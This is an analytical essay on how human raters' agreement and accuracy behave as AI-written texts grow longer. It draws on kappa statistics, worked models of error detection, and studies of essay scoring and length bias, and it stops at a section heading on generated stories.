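# How rater agreement and accuracy change as AI output length grows

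## Agreement, accuracy and three ways length could affect them

Developers of AI systems use people's judgments of AI-written text to train new systems and compare existing ones. Most of these texts used to be short, such as a translated sentence or a one-paragraph summary, but many are now research reports, which are long, cited documents that an AI system writes after searching many sources. People may not be able to judge a twenty-page report as well as they judge a paragraph. Their judgments can be measured by agreement and accuracy. Agreement is how often different raters give the same judgment of the same text, or how close their judgments are. Accuracy is how often a rater's judgment matches an independently established answer. Length might affect either one without affecting the other.

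### Who rates long texts

Most raters are paid crowd workers or specialists. According to *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020), many tasks need only someone who knows the language well, but long documents can call for experts. Yang, Chen and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years in practice, for the legal tasks in *JudgmentBench* (2026). Some raters give a whole-text rating, which is one score or preference for an entire text. Others give claim-level ratings, judging each clause, sentence or claim separately.

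Developers turn human preferences into a reward signal when they train a model, and benchmark builders turn them into rankings. Both also use human judgments to check model graders, which are language models that score or compare texts in place of a person. For *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 80 pairs of research reports, and their grader agreed with the human preference on 69. If people judge long reports badly, a grader that imitates them well will judge them badly too.

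### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to inflate, because two people who mark nearly everything "correct" will agree most of the time whether or not they read anything. Chance-corrected agreement takes out the part that raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates. For two raters the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

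κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two raters check the same 100 claims, and each marks 90 as correct and 10 as wrong. They both say "correct" on 85 claims and both say "wrong" on 5, so Pₒ is 0.90. Two people guessing at these rates would agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had marked half the claims wrong, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

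Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely in practice. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), three people checked whether model outputs contained the right answer. One pair of raters agreed on 97.0% of the outputs they shared, with a kappa of 0.90. Another pair agreed on 84.0%, but their kappa was only 0.38. One rater differed from the other two, accepting 12 of 27 outputs that two automatic scorers had both marked wrong, while the others accepted 1 of 23 and 0 of 26. When labels split evenly, the two measures lead to similar conclusions. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports 99.25% agreement and a kappa of 0.985, exactly what the formula gives when chance agreement is one half.

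Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each text one takes the share of rater pairs that agree, averages this over all the texts, and works out chance agreement from how often each label occurs across all raters together. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For two raters and unordered categories, alpha is nearly but not exactly equivalent to Cohen's kappa, because alpha pools the two raters' label rates and kappa keeps them separate. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, equates the two measures in this case.

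For numerical scores, researchers often report the standard deviation between raters, which is the spread of different people's scores for the same text, averaged over texts. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1. A small value may mean that raters agree. It may also mean that they all use the same small part of the scale, or that each score is an average over many claims, which reduces the spread even if raters agree no more on individual claims.

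### Agreement without accuracy

Two raters can agree perfectly on a claim even when both are wrong, which makes their accuracy on it zero. For example, a research report might state that a drug trial enrolled 4,200 patients when the cited paper gives 420. Both raters might mark the claim correct because they see a precise number followed by a citation.

Now let the report contain 100 claims, 10 of them false, and let both raters pass all 100. Agreement is 100% and accuracy is 90%, which looks respectable. But the detection rate, the share of the errors present that a rater finds, is zero. (Kappa has no value at all here: chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero.)

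Agreement constrains accuracy only loosely. When two raters choose between two labels and disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 10% of claims, their average accuracy can be anywhere from 5% to 95%, because they could be both right or both wrong on each of the other claims. High agreement is therefore compatible with almost any level of accuracy, although low agreement does prove that some labels are wrong.

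James makes the same point in measurement terms, where agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity, and adds that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. This is a particular worry for long texts, which raters seldom have time to check in full. Yang and colleagues raise the related concern that raters may converge on surface cues, which are features a person can see without checking the content, such as length, formatting or a confident tone.

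Few studies measure both agreement and accuracy on the same judgments. Yang and colleagues did, after prompting one model to write legal work at three levels of quality. When a lawyer chose between texts from two levels, the choice matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases and favored the higher level in 66.9%. The first figure measures agreement, while the second measures accuracy only if the prompts really produced better and worse work. A firmer test of accuracy uses known-answer items, which are claims or texts that researchers have already labeled correctly and hidden among the items to be rated. Some later studies do this with experts and planted errors.

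### What counts as length

Output length is the number of words or claims in the AI text that a rater judges. It can differ greatly from the length of the prompt or the source document. The prompts in *ResearchRubrics* (2025) average 88 words, while the reports that three commercial systems wrote in reply average about 1,800 to 7,600. A one-page summary of a novel is a short output with a long source. Raters may well struggle to judge it, but because of the novel rather than the length of the summary.

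Typical outputs span a wide range:

- **Summary.** A news summary is usually a paragraph of 50 to 100 words. A summary of a scientific paper or a book chapter may take a few hundred.
- **Chat answer.** Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, recorded conversations between 1,058 users and 20 models. The median answer had 561 tokens (word fragments), or about 420 words.
- **Long-form answer.** Mean answer length in *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of everyday and work-related research questions, ran from about 6,500 to 23,700 characters depending on the model. In English that would be roughly 1,100 to 3,900 words.
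- **Research report.** In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three dedicated research systems averaged 4,076, 5,298 and 8,987 words. The last figure is about 18 pages at 500 words a page.

The labels are loose. One small model in *DRBench Pro* averaged 630 words for what was supposed to be a research report.

Several other things, most obviously the number of claims, tend to rise with output length, and a study that only compares short texts with long ones measures all of them together. When *DRBench Pro* asked for reports of 1,200 words, the model Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank from 2,252 words to 1,198, and its score for covering the expected facts fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Longer reports may therefore deserve higher marks, so a preference for them is not automatically length bias, which is a tendency to rate a longer text higher than its content warrants. But extra words do not guarantee extra content.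 On one question, a report of 2,214 words covered 29% of the expected facts, while a rival's report of 1,372 words covered 46%.

Reading time rises too. At 240 words a minute, a typical chat answer takes under two minutes to read and a 9,000-word report takes about 37, not counting time spent checking cited sources. A rater given twenty minutes for either would have time left to check the chat answer but would get through only about half of the report.

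Difficulty can also affect agreement and accuracy. Long texts often answer harder questions, and the kind of task can matter more than the word count. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the items in six datasets into four groups by output length and measured how accurate model graders were in each group. Accuracy did not change with length in a consistent direction across the datasets. On WP-Bench, a dataset of subjective preferences, it showed no downward trend, and some graders did better on the longer texts. The graders were models, not people, but the result is a good reason not to compare raters on short texts from one dataset with raters on long texts from another and attribute the difference to length.

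### Three patterns

If length does harm judgment, it could do so in at least three ways, and each would leave different traces in the data.

| Pattern | Accuracy as output length grows | Chance-corrected agreement | Errors that raters miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | Declines a little with each added page | Declines as well | Scattered, and different for each rater |
| Collapse past a threshold | Holds steady, then drops steeply | Drops at about the same length | Mostly in the part after raters stop reading closely |
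| Hidden fall | Declines, slowly or suddenly | Holds or rises | The same for most raters, in passages that look well supported |

Accuracy should fall gradually if raters spread a limited amount of attention over more text. A sudden collapse would suggest a limit, perhaps on time or memory, beyond which people skim or give up. A study with only two lengths cannot distinguish these patterns, because a straight line fits any two points. Even with five lengths, an average can hide a collapse. If one rater gives up at 2,000 words, another at 4,000 and another at 7,000, their pooled accuracy will decline smoothly even though each rater's accuracy collapsed. Researchers would need to look at each rater's curve separately.

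The hidden fall, in which accuracy drops but agreement does not, is the most troublesome for anyone who monitors quality by agreement alone. Raters who cannot check everything rely on surface cues, and because they all see the same cues, they continue to agree. Adding more raters does not help much, because a majority vote cancels independent mistakes but not shared ones.

Percentage agreement can hide a fall in accuracy even when raters use no cues. For example, two raters might check 100 claims, 10 of them false, and never flag a true one. If each independently finds nine in ten of the errors, they will agree on about 98% of the claims. If each finds only one in ten, they will still agree on about 98%, because they both miss most of the errors. Kappa, however, drops from 0.89 to 0.09. If both raters had relied on the same cue, kappa would have stayed high too, and only comparing their ratings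 with known answers could have revealed the problem.

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), five models scored the same 680 responses to a creativity task, and their scores had a mean pairwise rank correlation of 0.77. Response length explained between 13% and 43% of the variance in each model's scores. A hidden fall in accuracy would produce results like these, but they don't prove one, because longer responses may have been more creative and the study had no independent measure of creativity.

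Perhaps none of the three holds, and raters with enough time do about as well on long texts as on short ones.

### The experiment that would decide

To separate these patterns, researchers could write ten false claims and plant all ten in each of five versions of a text, at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 words, then repeat this for many texts. The added material would have to be accurate, relevant and no harder to read than the rest. The researchers would place the errors at random. Several raters would judge each version, and no rater would see the same error twice. Raters would get the same number of seconds per word at every length, so that they did not have to rush the longer texts. The researchers would then compare detection rates, false alarms and kappa on the same claims at every length, and check whether whole-text ratings followed surface cues more closely as the texts grew.

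Keeping the number of errors at ten makes them rarer as the text gets longer, from one every 50 words in a 500-word version to one every 800 in an 8,000-word version. Raters who come across few errors may stop looking for them. A second set of versions, with errors at a constant rate per thousand words, would show how much of any decline came from rarity. A third set, with a fixed total checking time, would isolate the effect of length less well but be closer to ordinary practice, where few people will pay sixteen times as much to have a text sixteen times as long checked.

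Yang and colleagues used one feature of this design in a follow-up experiment, where they changed length on purpose. In their original data, the higher-quality text was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so they could not tell whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length. They therefore had the model rewrite the lower-quality texts to be longer than the better ones, and 12 of the original lawyers judged 300 of the altered pairs. The lawyers chose the better text 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

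Their simplest model of this result splits the lawyers' preference into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that does not:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over a coin toss was associated with length. This calculation assumes that being longer helps a text exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues caution that the result does not isolate length bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis. The experiment is decent evidence that expert preferences can depend on length or something that comes with it. But it changed only which of two texts was longer, without planting known errors or tying the lawyers' time to the word count, so it cannot distinguish a gradual fall in accuracy from a collapse.

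## What length does to the numbers when raters stay the same

Agreement and accuracy can change with length even if the raters stay the same. A longer text offers more chances to find an error and more claims to average over, and long texts usually vary more in length than short ones do. Three calculations, using hypothetical raters and round numbers for the parameters, illustrate how each of these affects the usual statistics.

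### Does the text contain any error?

Suppose two raters each answer this question, yes or no, about a text of n claims. Each claim is false with probability e = 0.03. Each rater catches a false claim with probability d = 0.5, independently of the other rater and of all other claims, and never flags a true one.

A rater flags any given claim with probability ed = 0.015, and so passes the whole text with probability A. Both raters pass a claim if it is true, or if it is false and both miss it, so they both pass the whole text with probability B:

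A = (1 − ed)ⁿ = 0.985ⁿ

B = (1 − e + e(1 − d)²)ⁿ = 0.9775ⁿ

The raters agree if both pass the text, which has probability B, or if both flag something in it, which has probability 1 − 2A + B. Adding the two gives

agreement = 1 − 2A + 2B

A rater's verdict is correct if the text has no false claims, since there are no false alarms, or if the rater flags something:

accuracy = (1 − e)ⁿ + 1 − A

| Claims in text | Texts with an error | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of verdict | Detection rate |
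|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 87% | 0.48 | 88% | 50% |
| 50 | 78% | 70% | 0.40 | 75% | 50% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 92% | 0.18 | 95% | 50% |

As texts get longer, agreement and accuracy fall and then recover, even though raters find half of the errors at every length. A 10-claim text usually has no errors. A 200-claim text has six on average, so each rater will almost certainly catch at least one. In between, a typical text has one or two errors, and a rater may easily miss them all. Accuracy is lowest at 46 claims and agreement at 54. A study comparing 10 claims with 50 would therefore suggest that raters do worse on longer texts, while one comparing 50 with 200 would suggest the opposite.

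High accuracy on the longest texts means very little. Someone who answered "yes" to every 200-claim text without opening it would be right 99.8% of the time, more often than a rater who reads the texts. Wrongly flagging true claims can also raise accuracy on long texts. If a rater also wrongly flags one true claim in a hundred, accuracy drops from 88% to 82% on 10-claim texts but rises from 95% to 99% on 200-claim texts.

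Kappa falls throughout, because at 200 claims nearly every verdict is "yes" and chance agreement reaches 91%. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of the same problem. Two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed almost every dog. Reporting agreement separately for each label helps. Agreement on the dogs was 94% for the common label and 22% for the rare one, and on the imaginary 200-claim texts it would be 96% and 22%.

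So a drop in kappa on longer texts does not show that raters got worse. Compared claim by claim, the same two raters agree on 98.5% of claims, with a kappa of 0.49, at every length.

In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) had a model check every claim in answers to 230 financial questions. A claim counted as unconfirmed if the checker refuted it or could not settle it. They sorted the answers of one system, Kimi K3, into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

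Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer can reverse a ranking. *AgenticFinBench* ran one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in two different software setups. In the first, it made 42 claims per answer and 0.92% of them were hallucinated, meaning that outside evidence refuted them and the system had found no support for them. In the second, it made 127 claims per answer and 0.62% were hallucinated, yet 42% of answers contained a hallucination, against 27% in the first. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar reversal in scores from a model grader. Concise answers looked more faithful to their sources than wordy ones, but wordy answers looked more faithful once the researchers controlled for length.

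Errors in real texts are not independent, however. Kimi K3's answers averaged 73 claims, and 4.25% of claims were unconfirmed. If errors were independent, about 96% of answers would contain at least one unconfirmed claim, but only 61% did. Variation in length explains some of that gap, but even in the group with the most claims, the figure was only 81%. The errors were concentrated in certain answers, with the worst tenth of the questions accounting for 62% of them.

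On long texts, the same rater skill can produce a kappa near 0.2 or near 1, depending only on how the errors are spread across texts. Suppose half of all texts have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 6%, so that the average is still 3%. With the same raters, who still detect 50% of errors, kappa now rises with length, from 0.53 at 10 claims to 0.75 at 50 and above 0.99 at 200. This is because the longest texts either have no errors, so both raters pass them, or have so many that both raters catch at least one.

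### Averaging over claims

The same two raters now score each text by the share of its claims they pass, and errors are again independent. On average, 97% of the claims are true, but each rater passes 98.5% because each misses half of the errors.

The typical gap (root mean square) between the two raters' scores is √(0.015/n), which is 3.9 percentage points at 10 claims, 1.7 at 50 and 0.9 at 200. The gap shrinks because random differences partly cancel in the average. The 1.5-point overestimate does not shrink, because both raters err in the same direction. At 10 claims, the overestimate is smaller than the gap, and the raters can see from the gap that their scores are uncertain. By 200 claims, the overestimate is larger than the gap, and the two scores nearly match even though both are too high.

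Whether agreement appears to improve with length depends on the statistic. The standard deviation between raters falls steadily, but the correlation between their scores across texts stays at 0.49. This is because each text's true score is also an average over independent claims, so the true differences between texts shrink just as fast. If some texts were more reliable than others throughout, as the financial answers seem to be, the correlation would rise with length.

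Random error may not shrink as fast as 1/√n either. A strict rater is strict on every claim, and someone who trusts a particular website will trust it each time the text cites it. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the standard formula for the average of several judges whose errors are correlated, and the same algebra applies to one rater's judgments of n claims. If each judgment has error variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, then

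variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The average of judgments on n claims is as precise as an average of n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judgments, where ρ is the correlation between judgments. With ρ = 0.1, 20 claims are equivalent to 6.9 independent judgments and 200 claims to only 9.6. The equivalent number never exceeds 10, however long the text is.

Extra raters help only to the extent that their mistakes differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much nine model graders' mistakes overlapped on short language-inference questions and found that the nine were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. The corresponding figure for people was 4.0 to 5.8, so they shared fewer mistakes, but still many. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten model graders are worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

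A majority vote can miss more than the average rater does. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of those images. The majority vote's miss rate rose as the researchers increased the number of voters from one to seven, because voting amplifies any mistake that most voters make.

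### A cue that every rater can see

The third calculation is about whole-text ratings. Let each rater's score be

score = a·quality + b·length + noise

Quality, length and noise are independent and each have a variance of 1, and each rater has separate noise. Two raters' scores then correlate at (a² + b²)/(a² + b² + 1), since the raters differ only in their noise. The correlation of a score with true quality, which stands in for accuracy here, is a/√(a² + b² + 1).

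| Weights | Correlation between raters | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Between the top and bottom rows, agreement rises slightly while the correlation with quality falls by more than half, so agreement alone doesn't reveal the fall. If the raters had only become less sensitive to quality, as in the middle row, agreement would have dropped to 0.22 and anyone monitoring it would have noticed. Relying on length as a cue brings agreement back up and lowers accuracy somewhat further.

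With unlimited raters, the noise would average out, and the mean score would correlate with quality at 0.98 under the top row's weights but only 0.45 under the bottom row's.

It may seem that the raters must have changed here, but they need not have. Because quality and length are in standard units, a and b depend on how much the texts differ as well as on what the raters care about. If raters add the same small bonus for each extra word, b grows fivefold when the spread of lengths does. Paragraph summaries might differ by fifty words, and research reports by thousands. Likewise a halves if the texts in a batch differ half as much in quality. (A bonus for each extra *percent* of length would soften the effect, and is perhaps more plausible.)

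The results depend heavily on the assumption that quality and length are independent. If length and quality had a correlation of 0.5, the bottom row's weights would produce scores that correlate 0.60 with quality, and length would be quite a useful cue. If the correlation between length and quality were −0.3, the scores would correlate 0.14 with quality. Both positive and negative correlations occur in practice. In *DRBench Pro*, one model's longer reports covered more of the expected facts, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that a model's wrong answers to questions tended to be longer than its right ones.

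Raters can also agree because they share a cue other than length. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalyzed 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated separately. For coherence, the reliability of the average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers, so each group was consistent. But the two groups' averages were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07 on the four qualities they rated. The crowd workers' scores depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on the summary's length. At least one group was therefore reliably measuring something other than what the researchers wanted, and this could not be detected from its agreement statistics.

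### When longer texts contain more errors

All of this assumes that the error rate stays fixed as texts grow. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus or a palace. They changed only the length they requested, from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each answer into single facts and compared each fact with a Wikipedia page, then with Google results if Wikipedia did not support it. An answer's factual precision is the share of its facts that had support.

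For the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These declines are small, but the error rate in the biographies rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the 500-word biographies had as many facts per word as the 100-word ones and were as accurate in their first 100 words, about 10.5% of the facts in the other 400 words were wrong, nearly twice the rate in the first 100.

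Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Errors cause more errors.** They put a mistake into the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue. Precision in the second sentence was 91.5%, against 92.0% without the planted mistake, and over all the later sentences it was slightly higher than before. An unsupported fact made the next one a little more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect had gone by the fact after that.
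- **The model loses track in a long text.** They had it write a 200-word section on a person's career after an "early life" section of between 100 and 400 words. Precision in the career section barely moved, from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, using the same topics overall. Splitting the space raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, for example from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career.

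They concluded that the model mostly runs out of reliable facts. The experiments are well designed, and I think the conclusion is probably right for this model, but the checker leaves me with some doubt.

The checker matched the majority view of three human annotators on 89.3% of 786 facts, so its error rate is larger than the decline it measured. Mistakes equally common at every length would leave the trend intact. But the checker counts a fact as wrong when it finds no support, and the facts a model states last are likely to be obscure, which makes them harder to look up even when they are true.

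Putting these error rates into the first calculation makes raters appear to improve as the texts get worse. If there is one claim for every ten words, the biographies grow from 10 claims to 50. With a detection rate of 50% and a constant error rate of 5.5%, verdict accuracy would stay at 81% and agreement would fall from 80% to 75%. If the error rate instead rises to 9.5% and the detection rate stays the same, accuracy rises to 92% and agreement to 87%.

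The decline varies by model. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found a trade-off between length and precision only in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote unusually long answers. The decline was much steeper in the small models, of 1 to 12 billion parameters, that Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) studied in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. When asked for five facts in one answer, those models got the first right 51% of the time and the fifth 30%. Their mistakes also clustered, with accuracy at 57% after four correct facts and 24% after three wrong ones. Kimi K3's rate of unconfirmed claims stayed steady as its answers grew longer, perhaps because a system that searches as it writes does not depend on what it learned in training. But its longer answers were replies to different questions, so the comparison is less direct than the one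 with GPT-4o.

### The weakest assumptions

The constant detection rate is the least realistic assumption. Suppose both raters stop after the first 50 claims of a 200-claim text. Their agreement and kappa stay at 70% and 0.40, the same as for a 50-claim text, but they find only one error in eight, and their verdicts are right 53% of the time instead of 75%. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply with no change in agreement if all raters stop at the same place.

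Detection also depends on how common errors are. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. An error rate of 3% per claim is in the range where people missed more, although checking prose may differ from searching images.

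The assumption that raters miss errors independently is almost as implausible. A citation to a real paper that does not support the claim is easier to miss than a date that contradicts the previous sentence, so raters will tend to miss the same errors. In the extreme case, every rater catches the same half of the errors and misses the rest. The detection rate is still 50% and accuracy is the same as in the first table, including the dip to 75%, but agreement is 100% at every length.

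Finally, the calculations treat every claim as either true or false. The three annotators who checked facts for Zhao and colleagues had full internet access and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, but they still disagreed on 13% of the facts. When the researchers reviewed a sample of these disagreements, they attributed 35% to how strict the annotators were, 26% to subjective or ambiguous statements, 15% to different interpretations of the facts and only 24% to mistakes. One disagreement was over whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt". At that rate, annotators would disagree on six or seven claims in a 50-claim text, and whether the text contains "any error" would depend as much on the rater's standards as on the rater's care.

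## Student essays and generated stories: short and long texts compared

The hypothetical raters above were equally skilled at every length, but real raters may not be. Much of the direct evidence comes from education, where testing companies pay people to score large amounts of student writing and also have expert scores for some of it.

### Accuracy and agreement on longer answers

Wolfe, Song and Jiao (2016), in *Features of difficult-to-score essays*, measured how readily raters gave each essay the score that experts had given it. In a linear regression, essay length and lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) together explained 25% of the variance in this ease of scoring. Shorter essays and essays with a more varied vocabulary were easier to score correctly.

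A quarter of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual ease of scoring, which is high for two features that a computer can count. It is harder to say how much of that variance length explains, because the simplest measure of lexical diversity, the share of words that are distinct, falls as a text grows and common words recur.

Differences in score probably don't fully explain why length predicts accuracy. They could explain some of it, because long essays tend to score highly and raters can misjudge an essay at the very top of the scale in only one direction. But the regression selected both features whether or not it also included the essay's expert score. A linear regression fits a straight line, so it can't distinguish a gradual fall in accuracy from a collapse.

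Leacock and colleagues reported a similar pattern for agreement on a large English test in conference papers from 2013 and 2014. According to Palermo (2022) in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, raters in those studies agreed less on longer responses and on questions that were more complex, required inference or drew on many details of a passage. Such questions probably also call for longer answers, so the effect of length may partly be an effect of difficulty.

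Live exam marking shows the same tendency, with the same complication. In *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, Bramley (2009) compared about 114,000 examiners' marks with those team leaders gave when re-marking the same answers. The marks came from 38 exam papers, mostly for students aged 16 to 18. On a typical one-mark question, the two marks matched exactly about 99% of the time, and they matched less often on questions worth more marks.

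Much of that fall may come from the larger number of marks available rather than from reading longer answers. Suppose the gap between two markers has a standard deviation of 5% of the maximum mark before it is rounded to the nearest whole mark. They will agree exactly about 99% of the time on a 4-mark question but only about 20% of the time on a 40-mark question, although they are equally close in percentage terms.

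Comparing questions worth the same number of marks avoids this problem. Among these questions, examiners matched their team leader about six percentage points less often when an answer needed two or more sentences than when it needed a diagram, formula or tick. But a paragraph differs from a diagram in more than length. Bramley also compared questions by how much space the examiner had to search for the answer, which is closer to a test of length, and found only a small effect.

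### Hidden expert-scored responses

Palermo's study is a good model for measuring rater accuracy at scale. In 2017, about 1.7 million students in 11 US states and territories took an English test that included short written answers, which raters scored from 0 to 2. The scoring system mixed in answers that experts had already scored, without identifying them to the raters. These made up 5% of everything the raters scored.

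The resulting data contain 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to 15,087 hidden answers. That is about 43 scores per answer and 485 per rater, enough to separate the effect of a difficult answer from the effect of a poor rater. For every score, Palermo took the absolute difference between the rater's score and the experts', and modeled it as a sum:

difference = average + team + question + rater + answer + remainder

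The average difference was 0.15 points, which is like missing the expert score by one point on every seventh answer. The variance around that average divided as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Team of raters | 0.7% |
| Question | 2.9% |
| Rater | 2.9% |
| Individual answer | 22.1% |
| Remainder | 71.4% |

The answer being scored therefore mattered nearly eight times as much as the rater. Raters' experience, education and current teaching jobs made no difference to accuracy. Pinot de Moira (2013), in *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability*, likewise traced most of the variation in marking reliability to the peculiarities of individual responses. But Palermo cites an analysis of England's A-level exams that put the share at 2% or less.

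The study did not test how much of the 22% length explains. Palermo's model included eight text features, such as lexical diversity, varied sentence structure and cohesion, but not length. The study also excluded essays to focus on shorter answers. Together with the type of task and the students' grade level, the eight features explained 13% of the variance between answers, or about 3% of the total, which leaves most of what makes an answer hard to score unexplained.

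The large remainder could also hide an effect of length. It includes each rater's inconsistency from one answer to the next and any tendency of particular raters to misjudge particular kinds of answer. If some raters judged long answers well and others judged them badly, much of that difference would be counted in the remainder.

The "known" score is also itself a judgment. Exam boards in England hold meetings to settle the definitive marks for their hidden answers. For *The interrelations of features of questions, mark schemes and examinee responses*, Suto, Bramley and Black (2010) sent observers to five of these meetings, where panels settled 2,025 marks. In all five subjects, how long the panel discussed an answer and how hard they found it to agree strongly predicted how well markers later matched the definitive mark. Presumably the answers that divided the panel also divided the markers.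 A rater who misses the definitive mark on such an answer may not have made a mistake in any ordinary sense.

### Why longer essays get higher scores

Longer essays usually get higher scores, even when the scoring rubric does not mention length. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, cite a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and score. Word count explained 39% of the variance in scores on the essay in the SAT, a US college admissions test. Condor (2024) reports in *Predicting Short Response Ratings with Non-Content Related Features* that length also predicts the scores of short written answers in mathematics.

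Critics call this a bias that encourages wordiness. The usual reply is that better writers write more, because developing an argument takes space and fluent writers produce more words before time runs out.

Fleckenstein and colleagues tested whether essay length predicts scores beyond what English proficiency explains. They used 2,389 essays by German and Swiss students, who had 30 minutes to write in English about what makes a good teacher. The essays ran from 41 to 727 words, with a mean of 311. They estimated each student's proficiency from grades, reading and listening tests, and the student's own view of their writing. More proficient students wrote more, but the correlation was only 0.36. Proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding length raised this to 62%.

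So better English accounts for only part of the advantage of long essays. The rest may not be bias either, because the proficiency measure did not directly test writing ability. A student who reads English well may be poor at building an argument in it, which could make an essay both shorter and worse.

The trained raters who scored these essays agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.67. This agreement doesn't establish that their scores were accurate, because a shared preference for length would also raise it.

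In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues chose 45 of the essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same mix of expert scores. 84 trainee teachers each rated nine of them with the experts' rubric. The first three columns of numbers below show the trainees' average ratings. The last shows their typical (root mean square) distance from the expert score, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

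| Essay length | Expert score 2 | Expert score 3 | Expert score 4 | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 261 words | 2.33 | 3.04 | 3.95 | 1.18 |
| 262 to 318 words | 1.61 | 3.15 | 3.58 | 1.22 |
| 319 words or more | 1.49 | 2.85 | 3.76 | 1.17 |

The trainees gave the shorter essays higher ratings, mostly among the weak ones. This looks like a bias against length, but it could arise even if the trainees had no such bias. Suppose that

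expert score = quality + b·length

trainee score = quality + c·length

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

trainee score = expert score + (c − b)·length

Because the expert score is fixed, the experiment can measure only the difference between c and b. If experts reward length, a long essay that they scored 2 must be worse in other respects than a short essay with the same score, and trainees who ignored length would rate the long one lower. The negative result therefore suggests that the trainees gave length less weight than the experts did, but it doesn't show which group was right.

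Fleckenstein and colleagues side with the experts because they find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained raters. This argument is not very strong, since they cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did. Training may teach raters to reward long essays as well as to recognize good writing.

The last column of the table, which is more relevant to accuracy, shows that the trainees were about as far from the expert scores on long essays as on short ones. This does not fit well with the result of Wolfe and colleagues. The difference in length may have been too small to affect accuracy, since the long group began at 319 words. Both studies also measure accuracy against expert scores. If experts reward length more than other raters do, some of the apparent inaccuracy on long essays is a disagreement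 about how much length should count.

### Generated stories of five, ten and twenty sentences

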